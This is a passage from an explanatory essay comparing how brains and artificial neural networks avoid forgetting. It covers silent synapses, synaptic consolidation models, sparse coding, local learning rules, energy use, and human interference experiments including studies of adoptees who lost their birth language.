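Another experiment suggests that a memory consists of more than stronger synapses. Hoshiba and colleagues describe how researchers in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory taught mice to fear a box and then gave them a drug that prevents synapses from strengthening. The mice seemed to forget the box, but they froze in fear when the researchers used light to reactivate the neurons that had been active during training. Some of the memory had survived, though the mice could not recall it in the normal way.

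### Silent synapses in reserve

The brain could also avoid overwriting old memories by keeping unused synapses ready for new memories. At a typical excitatory synapse, the sending neuron releases glutamate, which opens AMPA receptors on the receiving neuron and lets in current. Some synapses have only NMDA receptors, which magnesium blocks until the receiving neuron is active. A signal from the sending neuron normally has no effect at these synapses, so they are called silent. Neuroscientists had found them in young brains but thought the adult cortex had few.

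In *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex*, Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett (2022) expanded brain tissue from four adult mice to about four times its length to see finer detail under a microscope. They examined 2,234 protrusions on neurons in the visual cortex. About 30% were filopodia (thin protrusions without a head), roughly ten times the share found in earlier studies. About a quarter of the synapses had no AMPA receptors, and these were on the filopodia. When they released glutamate at single synapses in slices of living brain tissue, all 21 spines they tested responded and none of the 22 filopodia did.

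They then released glutamate at a filopodium and made the neuron fire 10 milliseconds later, repeating this 40 times. Within minutes, the silent synapses began to respond. The same treatment did not change ordinary spines, even with more than twice as many repetitions. Vardalaki told MIT News that silent synapses let the brain form new memories "without overwriting the important memories stored in mature synapses".

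That is plausible, but the experiment did not test memory. It used brain slices, and its main pairing test included only seven ordinary spines. Mature spines do change during learning in living mice. Some of the spines that Hayashi-Takagi erased with light had existed before training and had grown during it.

New synapses can also disturb an old memory even if no old synapse changes. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 1, and an old pattern gives it 0.9, so it doesn't fire. If the neuron gains a synapse of strength 0.2 that is active in the old pattern, its input rises to 1.1 and it fires when it shouldn't. The new units in continual backpropagation can cause the same problem once their outgoing weights grow.

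### Fast and slow processes in one synapse

The stability-plasticity dilemma applies to single synapses too, and a simple model shows how severe it is. Suppose each of N synapses is either weak or strong, and each new memory has a probability q of setting any given synapse to the strength it needs. After t more memories, the strength of the original memory's trace, relative to the noise from all the others, is about

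q × √N × e^(−q × t)

An ideal observer who could read every synapse could detect the memory until this ratio fell to about 1. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, give the resulting lifetime, here counted in memories:

lifetime = ln(q × √N) / q

With 100 million synapses and q = 0.1, a memory lasts until about 69 others have followed it. With a hundred times as many synapses, it lasts for only about 92. Reducing q to 0.00027 in the smaller network extends the lifetime to about 3,700 memories. However, the trace then starts at only 2.7 times the noise, so a faint or incomplete reminder might not retrieve it.

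Models from the 1980s seemed to avoid this problem. *Memory capacity of neural network models* (Fusi, 2021) explains that they let synaptic strengths grow without limit, so the number of memories they could hold grew in proportion to the size of the network. Real synapses have limits, and one estimate is that they can reliably take no more than 26 different strengths.

In 2005, Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed the cascade model, in which a synapse has hidden levels of stability as well as a strength. If a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, its strength stays the same, but it can move to a deeper level, where it is harder to weaken. If each level halves the chance of change, a synapse ten levels down has only about a one in a thousand chance of changing with each new memory. When it does change, it returns to the most changeable level. New memories therefore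 start strong, and parts of them become stable.

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, improved on this with a model that works like a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength, so adding liquid strengthens the synapse and removing it weakens the synapse. Liquid flows slowly between the beakers until their levels match. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before, and each tube is half as large, so every step along the row is about four times slower. Ten beakers are enough to cover a span of about two million memories.

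Liquid flows both ways between the beakers, so if a brief experience lowers the level in the first, liquid from the others gradually raises it again. In one simulation, weakening a synapse had a lasting effect after five strengthening events, but the effect soon wore off after 50 such events.

The table compares the models. The last column shows how a memory's lifetime changes when the number of synapses rises from 100 million to 10 billion.

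| Model | Initial strength of a memory | How the trace fades | Lifetime grows with | Effect of 100 times more synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two strengths, fast changes | √N | exponentially | log N | 23 more memories, if q = 0.1 |
| Two strengths, slow changes | independent of N | exponentially | √N | 10 times longer |
| Cascade | √N | as 1/t | √N | 10 times longer |
| Connected beakers | √N | as 1/√t | N / log N | about 80 times longer |

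For a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, Benna and Fusi calculate that their model could increase capacity by a factor of almost ten million over earlier models with limited synapses. This is an upper limit for an ideal observer, whereas a real brain has to retrieve the memory through its own neurons. The calculation also assumes that memories are random and unrelated, and that strengthening and weakening balance out. Performance drops sharply if they don't. Five hundred questions in a row about lost cards would break these assumptions by pushing many weights in the same direction.

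This may be why Zenke and Laborieux report only limited success with the cascade model in deep networks. The beaker model has done better in some small tests. In 2018, Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath used it for the weights of reinforcement learning agents. The agents forgot less when they alternated between two simple tasks, and they relied less on a replay buffer. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this method works without a signal marking when one task ends and another begins.

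Artificial networks may need such synapses less than brains do. A 4-byte weight can take billions of values, far more than a synapse with 26, and a lack of capacity does not cause catastrophic forgetting. A slow variable can pull the weights back towards old values even when those values are no longer right. If the bank's assistant had learned the 500-euro limit from thousands of examples, the clerk's correction might wear off as the weakening did in the simulation.

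### How little two sparse codes overlap

The brain can also limit interference by using different neurons for different memories. The fruit fly's memory for smells is a clear example. Each half of the fly's brain has a structure called the mushroom body, with about 2,000 neurons known as Kenyon cells. A smell activates only about 5–10% of them. If the fly gets an electric shock while it smells something, other neurons release dopamine, which weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to neurons that promote approach. The fly then tends to avoid that smell.

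If each smell activates a random 5% of 2,000 cells, two smells activate 100 cells each and share about 5. Learning about one smell then changes the synapses of only 5% of the cells that the other uses. If each smell activated half the cells, two smells would share about 500 of their 1,000 active cells. In general, when a fraction f of n cells is active, two random codes share about

f² × n

cells. The same square appears when learning changes only synapses between two active neurons. With 5% of neurons active on each side, a new memory changes at most 0.25% of the synapses. Fusi points out that this can greatly extend memory lifetimes, and that the benefit can be combined with that of complex synapses.

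In 2014, Andrew Lin, Gero Miesenböck and colleagues tested whether flies need sparse activity. A single large neuron in each mushroom body normally inhibits the Kenyon cells. When the researchers disrupted this inhibition, more Kenyon cells responded to each smell and the responses became more alike. The flies could still learn to tell very different smells apart, but not similar ones. The experiment shows that sparse codes help separate memories, though it did not test whether flies forget old smells as they learn many new ones.

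Overlap between smells still accumulates as a fly learns more of them. If each smell activates a random 5% of the cells, then after the fly has learned about 20 other smells, learning will have changed the synapses of about 64% of the cells that respond to the first smell. Similar smells share more cells, so they interfere sooner.

Sparse codes also hold less information per memory and start with a weaker trace, as Fusi notes, and very sparse codes, like those in French's networks, generalise poorly. Unlike a deep network, the fly doesn't have to learn its codes. The wiring that brings smells to its Kenyon cells is largely random and changes little with learning, so the codes stay the same while the fly learns what each smell means. In a deep network, a change to an early layer can alter the codes for everything the network has learned.

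### Separate branches of one neuron

A neuron may also separate memories by storing them on different dendrites. Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca²⁺ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, recorded neurons in the motor cortex of mice running forwards or backwards on a treadmill. The two tasks caused calcium spikes, large electrical events within a dendrite, on different branches of the same neurons. Spines that were active during a spike became stronger and stayed that way.

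The researchers then inactivated a type of inhibitory neuron that helps to keep the branches separate. The two tasks now often caused spikes on the same branch, and learning one task weakened spines that the other had strengthened. The mice also lost some of their improvement on the first task when they learned the second. The experiment links a loss of separation to weaker synapses and forgetting, but inactivating inhibitory neurons has other effects on the cortex. It also tested only two ways of running, while the brain has to remember thousands of skills.

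Using dendritic branches has an advantage over activating fewer neurons, because one neuron can take part in many memories. In the model from *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory*, storage capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of dendrites, even with simple synapses. Sparse memory finetuning applies a similar principle to language models.

### Place fields from a single event

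Backpropagation uses the strengths of later connections to work out how to change each weight. A synapse probably has no access to those strengths. It does have access to the activity of the two neurons it connects and to chemicals, such as dopamine, that reach it from elsewhere. Learning rules that use only signals available at the synapse are called local.

One of the fastest known local rules operates in the hippocampus. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, recorded neurons in mice running on a treadmill. When a mouse reached a chosen spot, the researchers injected current into a neuron that did not yet respond to any location. This caused a plateau potential, a strong electrical event that lasts a fraction of a second. A single plateau potential could turn the neuron into a place cell, which then fired around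 that spot on later laps.

The event strengthened inputs that had been active up to several seconds before or after it. If a mouse runs at 20 centimetres per second, an input that was active two seconds earlier represents a place 40 centimetres back. On the next lap, the neuron can therefore start firing before the mouse reaches the place where the event happened, which could help it predict where it is going.

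The rule shows that a brain can make large, useful changes after one experience, which ordinary gradient training struggles to do. But it doesn't prevent overwriting. In 2021, Aaron Milstein, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues triggered plateau potentials in neurons that already had a place field. The field tended to move to the place where the potential was triggered, because the rule weakened strong inputs from the old location. Hippocampal memories may survive such changes because each uses few neurons and replay can transfer them to the cortex. The plateau potential also seems to signal when a neuron should store something, rather than what the right answer would have been.

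### Eligibility traces and e-prop

Many rewards and errors arrive after the activity that caused them. A synapse could handle this delay by keeping an eligibility trace, as Stream-X does, and turning the trace into a lasting change when the signal arrives. In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found evidence for this in slices of mouse brain. Dopamine made recently stimulated spines grow only if it arrived about 0.3 to 2 seconds after the stimulation.

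Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, showed how much a network can learn this way. Their method, e-prop, works with artificial neurons that send brief pulses as real ones do. In its simplest form, each synapse updates a trace e at every step:

e ← d × e + input

Here d sets how fast the trace fades. When an error signal L reaches the receiving neuron, the weight changes by

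−η × L × e

If d is 0.9 and an input arrives ten steps before the error, 35% of its trace is left. The full method also adjusts the trace for how sensitive the neuron was to its input.

In e-prop, each synapse needs only its own trace, so a layer of 1,024 neurons needs about a million traces, while real-time recurrent learning would need 1.1 billion sensitivities. E-prop saves this memory by ignoring how a neuron's pulses affect later errors through other neurons. It still came close to backpropagation through time on speech recognition, and it learned to play two Atari games.

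These results show that local traces can support difficult learning, but they don't explain where the error signal comes from. E-prop works best when each neuron receives a signal about its own contribution to the error, while dopamine reaches many neurons at once. The traces also fade within seconds, so a person who hears a complaint on Friday about an answer they gave on Monday would have to remember Monday's conversation to learn from it. The rule doesn't prevent interference either, because a new error can change any synapse with a recent trace, including one that an old memory depends on.

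### Letting activity settle before changing weights

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) try to reduce interference more directly in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. In their theory, prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity pattern they should have after learning, and the synapses then change to make that pattern more likely. In backpropagation, by contrast, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result.

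In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day, it can't hear the water because its ear is injured, but it can still smell the salmon. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

A small network shows how the two methods differ. The sight of the river has the value 1 and activates a hidden neuron h through a weight w. The hidden neuron predicts the sound through a weight a and the smell through a weight b. All three weights start at 1, so the network predicts 1 for both. The correct values are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Prospective configuration first finds the value of h that minimises the total mismatch:

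½(h − w)² + ½(0 − a × h)² + ½(1 − b × h)²

This gives h = ⅔. Each weight then takes a step that reduces its own part of the mismatch. w and a fall, while b rises to compensate for the hidden neuron's lower activity. The table compares this step with a backpropagation step that reduces the sound prediction by the same amount.

| Method | Predicted sound (correct: 0) | Predicted smell (correct: 1) |
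|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Settling first, smell present | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Settling first, smell unknown | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Settling first protects the smell prediction only because the bear can smell the fish at that moment. If the bear had a cold and got no information about the smell, the hidden neuron would settle at ½ and b would not change. The smell prediction would then fall further than with backpropagation. Similarly, the method could protect other answers that the assistant can check during the clerk's correction, but the assistant has no information about whether the mortgage answers are still right.

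In simulations, Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned better than backpropagation in several situations that animals face, such as learning from one example at a time, from few examples or while tasks change. It also reproduced patterns seen in experiments on human and rat learning. These are indirect tests, and the networks were small. Nobody has shown that cortical activity settles in this way before synapses change. On ordinary processors, the settling takes many rounds of calculation for each update, although a brain or a specialised chip could do it in parallel.

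### Memory and computation in one place

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, including what it uses to see, move and keep the body alive. One reason it needs so little power is that each synapse both stores its strength and applies it to incoming signals. A computer usually stores its weights in one place and calculates in another, so it uses energy to move them. At roughly 4 picojoules per bit, a typical figure for the fast memory in AI servers, reading the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-weight language model takes about 4.5 joules. The model reads all of its weights for each token, so producing 20 tokens per second for one person would take about 90 watts for this alone.

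Chips that keep memory next to the calculating circuits can save much of that energy. IBM's NorthPole, which Dharmendra Modha and colleagues presented in 2023, classified images with about 1/25 of the energy used by a graphics processor made with comparable technology. But each NorthPole chip has only 224 MB of memory, so holding a model with 70 billion 2-byte weights would take about 625 chips. NorthPole was also designed to run trained networks, not to train them.

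Sparse activity also saves energy. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for perhaps fewer than 1% of its neurons to be highly active at once. The brain may therefore use sparse codes partly to save energy, with less interference as an additional benefit.

Changing synapses takes energy as well. In 2005, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki found that fruit flies that had formed long-term memories coped less well without food and water. A less stable type of memory, which doesn't require new proteins, had no such effect. Pierre-Yves Plaçais and Thomas Preat later showed that starving flies stop forming long-term memories of unpleasant events, and that flies forced to form these memories died sooner.

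The brain might save energy by first storing changes in a temporary form that uses little energy, then making only the net result permanent. Suppose a synapse receives 100 changes of equal size, each equally likely to strengthen or weaken it. It typically ends up only about ten steps from where it started, so waiting would require about ten permanent steps instead of 100. Ho Ling Li and Mark van Rossum proposed a method of this kind in 2020 and found that it saved a great deal of energy in simulated networks. Waiting would also give the brain time to discard changes that later experience contradicts.

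Comparing the brain's 20 watts with an AI server's power consumption is misleading because a server works for many people at once. If a server draws 10 kilowatts and answers 500 people at the same time, each person's share is also 20 watts, and only while the server is answering them. At a constant 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, as much as about 370 such brains. But the energy used for training is also shared, because developers can copy a trained model for millions of users, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

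The brain's advantage is clearer when it is compared with a model that learns separately from each user. In the example above, reading the weights takes about 0.35 watts per person when 256 people share them, but 90 watts when each person has a private copy. The brain's power use doesn't depend on such sharing, because its synapses serve only one individual.

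## How much people and animals forget too

Replay, stable synapses and sparse activity reduce interference in the brain, but they do not eliminate it. Psychologists have measured interference in human memory since 1893, when John Bergström timed people as they sorted 80 cards into piles according to the word or picture on each card. MacLeod reports in *Interference theory* that when Bergström moved the piles and asked for a second sort, people took considerably longer and often put cards where they used to go. A second deck with different words or pictures caused almost no delay, so fatigue could not explain the result.

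In that experiment, old learning got in the way of new learning, which psychologists call proactive interference. Forgetting in neural networks corresponds to retroactive interference, in which new learning weakens older memories.

### Two lists of word pairs

The best-known measurement of retroactive interference in people is a 1959 experiment by J. M. Barnes and Benton Underwood, which McCloskey and Cohen later repeated with a network. People first learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", then had between 1 and 20 trials to learn a new adjective for each syllable. They could still recall more than 80% of the first adjectives after one trial and about half after 20.

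Barnes and Underwood asked people for both adjectives. Earlier researchers had asked only for the first one that came to mind, so people might have remembered the old adjective but given the newer one. According to MacLeod, Barnes and Underwood concluded that people had become less likely to produce the old adjectives but had not lost them from memory.

This curve became a standard for networks because it shows how much interference is normal. Researchers expected a network to forget something, so McCloskey and Cohen had to show that it forgot far more, and far more suddenly, than people do on the same task. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French argues that any plausible model of human memory should forget gradually, because people do. Some networks may now meet this standard. *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024) reports that networks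 with much more capacity than a task requires can learn new items and still remember the old ones.

People did much better than the 1989 network, but they still lost about half of a short list in one session. Some of what they lost seems to have been still stored but hard to recall. In 1948, Underwood found that people recalled the second of two lists better than the first after five hours, but recalled both equally well after two days, because recall of the second list had dropped while recall of the first had not. People also forgot less of the first list if they learned the second in a different room. Networks can retain traces of a forgotten task too, but a frozen network's old answers never return by themselves, because its weights do not change over time.

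Rats may forget more completely. French describes experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food that became available a fixed time after each trial began. Some rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned 40 seconds no faster than they had learned 8, and French suggests that learning the second duration had erased the first. Rats that had learned both durations together could switch between them quickly, much as a network keeps two tasks if its training alternates between them. The evidence for complete forgetting is weak, however, because it compares changes in opposite directions, and rats may find it harder to learn a longer wait than a shorter one.

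### One garden at a time

The order of practice also affects people and networks differently. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked people to decide which trees to plant in two gardens. In one garden, a tree's growth depended on how leafy it was, and in the other on how many branches it had. People had to learn this from feedback over 400 attempts. One group practised 200 times in one garden and then 200 times in the other, while another group saw the gardens in random order. Everyone then took a test on new trees, with the gardens in random order and no feedback.

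The people who had practised in blocks did better, although they had switched gardens only once before the test. People in the mixed group were more likely to use one compromise rule for both gardens, based on both leaves and branches.

An image-recognition network showed the opposite pattern. It learned both gardens almost perfectly when its training mixed them, but when it trained on one and then the other, its accuracy on the first fell to chance.

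In a further experiment, Flesch and colleagues asked people to arrange the trees by similarity before they knew anything about the gardens. Those who arranged them by leafiness and branchiness benefited more from blocked practice. To give the network similar prior knowledge, the researchers trained a second network to compress pictures of trees into two numbers, which came to represent leafiness and branchiness. They then used this second network to process the images for the original one. The combined network forgot less of the first garden, though it still forgot some.

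### When blocks help people

*Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* also found an advantage for blocked practice. People read 200 short stories, each set in one of two cafés, and predicted what would happen next, which depended on the café. But when Flesch and colleagues used rules that combined leaves and branches in a way that is hard to put into words, the groups scored about the same.

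Habibi, Senoussi and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of blocked versus interleaved training regimes and sleep*, taught people three ways of classifying insects. In one experiment, the blocked group scored 80% by the end of training and the interleaved group 67%, but on the test they scored 75% and 73%. In a second experiment, people saw the insect before they knew which task applied, and the possible answers were meaningful words such as "urban" and "rural". The blocked group then stayed ahead on the test.

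*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests that people learn better in blocks when a short rule describes the task, and better from mixed practice when no such rule exists. It relates this to neural networks, which can benefit from blocks when they work out a rule from examples in their input, but do worse with blocks when they learn by changing their weights. If this is right, people in the garden experiment may have kept two rules in mind, like a language model with two rules in its prompt. Their success would then be weak evidence about how the brain protects long-term memories.

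*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* offers a different explanation, in which the brain's signal about the current task lags. Suppose the signal is an equal mixture of the garden on the current attempt and the garden on the previous one. With blocks of 200, the signal mixes the two gardens only on the first attempt after the switch. In random order, it mixes them on about half of all attempts, so people partly learn each rule for the wrong garden. A network with a lagging signal reproduced people's difficulty with mixed practice.

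### Lumpers and splitters

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* that people can overwrite what they know much as networks do. They had 305 people learn where six plants grow on a circular dial in summer and in winter. Each plant's winter location was a fixed angle from its summer location, such as 120° clockwise. People then learned six new plants and finally returned to the first six. In this last stage, they saw the correct summer locations but not the winter ones.

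For one group, the angle stayed the same for the new plants. For the others, it changed by 30° or by 180°. The 30° group found the new plants easier to learn than the 180° group did, because the old rule was nearly right. Their average error rose by about 32° less when they moved to the new plants. But when they returned to the old plants, they were also about 20 percentage points more likely than the 180° group to use the new angle.

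Small two-layer networks showed the same pattern in a more extreme form. They applied the new rule to all the old plants after a 30° change and to none of them after a 180° change. A network used the same directions of hidden activity for both sets of plants when the rules were similar. Opposite rules led it to develop perpendicular directions, so learning the second rule left the first intact. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also reports that partly similar tasks interfere with each other in both brains and networks.

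People in the 30° group differed greatly from one another. Of the 80 who had learned the new rule, 38 went on to apply it to the old plants, and 42 returned to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the 38 lumpers and the 42 splitters. Networks behaved more like lumpers if they started with small weights, and more like splitters if they started with large ones. In the table, an accuracy of 1 means no error, and random guesses would average 0.5.

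| | Lumpers | Splitters | Networks with small starting weights | Networks with large starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy on first meeting the new plants | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on the first plants' summer locations | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Lumpers were better at using the rule, and splitters were better at remembering individual plants. Networks with large starting weights matched the splitters better than networks with replay or elastic weight consolidation did, so the splitters probably avoided interference by memorising. The experiment took about 35 minutes, which may have been too short for the brain's slower ways of protecting memories to work.

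Lumpers who applied the new rule to the old plants may have remembered the old angle and assumed that it was out of date, which is how the bank's assistant should treat the old withdrawal limit. Nobody told people whether the angle had changed for all plants or only for the new ones, and the final stage gave them no way to find out. However, lumpers were also worse at remembering whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment, at 75.5% against 90.2%, which suggests that some of them had merged the two tasks.

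The plant experiment does not contradict the benefit of blocked practice found in the garden experiment, because Holton and colleagues had no group with mixed practice. In both experiments, people made mistakes when they treated two tasks as one. Mixed practice encouraged this in the garden experiment, while the blocked group learned two unrelated rules and had a picture of the garden to tell them apart. In the plant experiment, only the new plants marked the change, and a difference of 30° was easy to overlook.

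The networks in the two experiments also had different kinds of input. In the plant experiment, each plant had its own input, so training on new plants could not change the weights from the old plants' inputs to the hidden layer. The garden network processed every tree through the same weights, which probably explains why it forgot even an unrelated rule.

### Adoptees who forgot their first language

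International adoption is a much longer test, because many adopted children stop hearing their first language completely. They usually forget it within months, even if they move as late as age nine, according to The Conversation's *When adopted children forget their birth language, it may not be lost*.

In 2003, Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested eight adults who had moved from Korea to France between the ages of about three and nine. The eight adults did no better on tests of Korean than French people who had never learned it. Brain scans showed no special response to Korean sentences compared with sentences in other languages they did not know.

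In 2014, Lara Pierce and colleagues did find a trace. The Independent's *Unconscious languages* describes how they scanned the brains of three groups of Canadian girls, aged 9 to 17, who listened to Mandarin. One group, adopted from China, had left at about 13 months on average and spoke only French. Another spoke both languages, and the third had never learned Chinese. The adopted girls used the same region of the left hemisphere as the bilingual girls when listening for the tones that distinguish Chinese words, while the third group did not. The adopted girls had no memory of Chinese and had not heard it for more than 12 years on average.

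Pallier's participants had used their first language for longer than Pierce's, so a lack of early exposure cannot explain why they showed no trace of it. The choice of test probably matters more. Pallier and colleagues played whole sentences, while Pierce and colleagues tested a basic distinction between sounds, which babies begin to learn in their first year. Pallier's study also had only eight adoptees, too few to rule out a weak effect. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* (Norrman, Bylund and Thierry, 2021) also found that adoptees kept an enhanced sensitivity to a sound contrast from their first language.

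Such traces can help with relearning. In *Early development of abstract language knowledge*, researchers trained Dutch-speaking adoptees from Korea to hear the difference between certain Korean consonants. The adoptees' pronunciation improved more than that of other Dutch speakers, even if they had left Korea before they could talk. But an earlier study found that adoptees who had studied Korean for about two years were no better at hearing its sounds than their classmates. Early exposure may speed up the first stage of relearning, after which other students catch up.

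A nine-year-old who forgets a language loses far more than a list of adjectives, and little remains by comparison. This is strong evidence that brains can forget even things they learned well. It is less clear whether interference caused the loss, because these children stopped using one language at the same time as they learned another, and disuse alone might explain it.

### Sensitive periods and ageing

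The ability to learn some things declines with age. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that keeping one of a young kitten's eyes closed made most neurons in its visual cortex stop responding to that eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. A sensitive period is a stage of life in which experience shapes part of the brain unusually strongly.

Language may have sensitive periods too, since people who start a second language as adults rarely sound like native speakers. Pallier (2017) contrasts two explanations. The brain's language circuits may lose plasticity as they mature, or using the first language may interfere by stabilising the connections a new language would need to change.

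Adoptees can help to separate these explanations because they no longer use their first language. Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, found that a second language does not completely replace the first, although adoptees' apparently total loss of their first language had suggested that it could. Children who had moved from China before the age of three did as well as other French speakers on a memory test with French sounds, but they also used brain regions involved in cognitive control.

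Sensitive periods resemble loss of plasticity in networks, but they differ in two ways. The brain partly controls when sensitive periods end, whereas a network loses plasticity as a side effect of training. In 2002, Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues restored some visual plasticity in adult rats by breaking down part of the material that surrounds neurons. Sensitive periods also affect only some kinds of learning. An adult who cannot acquire a native accent can still learn a new job, and the adult cortex seems to keep silent synapses in reserve. But in the ImageNet experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the network's hidden layers eventually gave almost no help with any new pair.

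In later life, people get worse at remembering arbitrary pairs, such as names and faces, although their vocabulary often keeps growing into their sixties. Accumulated knowledge may contribute to this decline. According to MacLeod, Underwood compared studies in 1957 that had tested people's memory for a list 24 hours after they learned it, and found that the more lists people had learned before, the less they remembered of the last one. This differs from loss of plasticity because these people could still learn the list but retained less of it.

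### What makes the comparison unfair

Researchers can test a network on everything it once learned, but adults are rarely tested on what they learned at school, so much of what they forget goes unnoticed. In 1984, Harry Bahrick tested people who had learned Spanish at school up to 50 years earlier. Their knowledge declined for three to six years and then stayed roughly stable for up to 30 years.

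People also keep practising old knowledge. A clerk who hears about the new withdrawal limit on Tuesday will probably answer a mortgage question on Wednesday, and answering it acts as a kind of replay. In most experiments on forgetting, the network never sees the old task again. Few people experience something similar, but adoptees who stop hearing a language can lose it within months.

Sleep gives people another advantage outside the laboratory. In 1924, John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach had two students learn lists by day and at night, and the students forgot much less when they slept afterwards than when they stayed awake. Short experiments like the one with plants leave sleep out, so people may remember less in them than they would in ordinary life. But a night's sleep does not always help. When Habibi and colleagues retested people 24 hours after the insect experiments, accuracy had stayed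 the same in one experiment and fallen in the other.

Prior experience gives people an even bigger advantage. *Interference and Forgetting* points out that people rarely learn anything entirely new after early childhood. The garden network started with random weights and trained on 10,000 examples per garden, while people needed only 200 because they already knew what trees look like. A pretrained language model is a fairer comparison to an adult than an untrained network is, though it was trained on far more text than any person has read.

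The choice of participants also matters. Flesch and colleagues recruited 768 people but analysed only the 583 who scored above 55% on the final test. This excluded people who never learned the rules, but may also have excluded some who learned them and then mixed them up. Holton and colleagues analysed 305 of the 417 people they recruited. When they measured interference, they also left out the 14% of people in the 30° and 180° groups who had not learned the new rule. This is reasonable because a rule someone never learned cannot interfere with an older one, but it means the interference results describe only successful learners.
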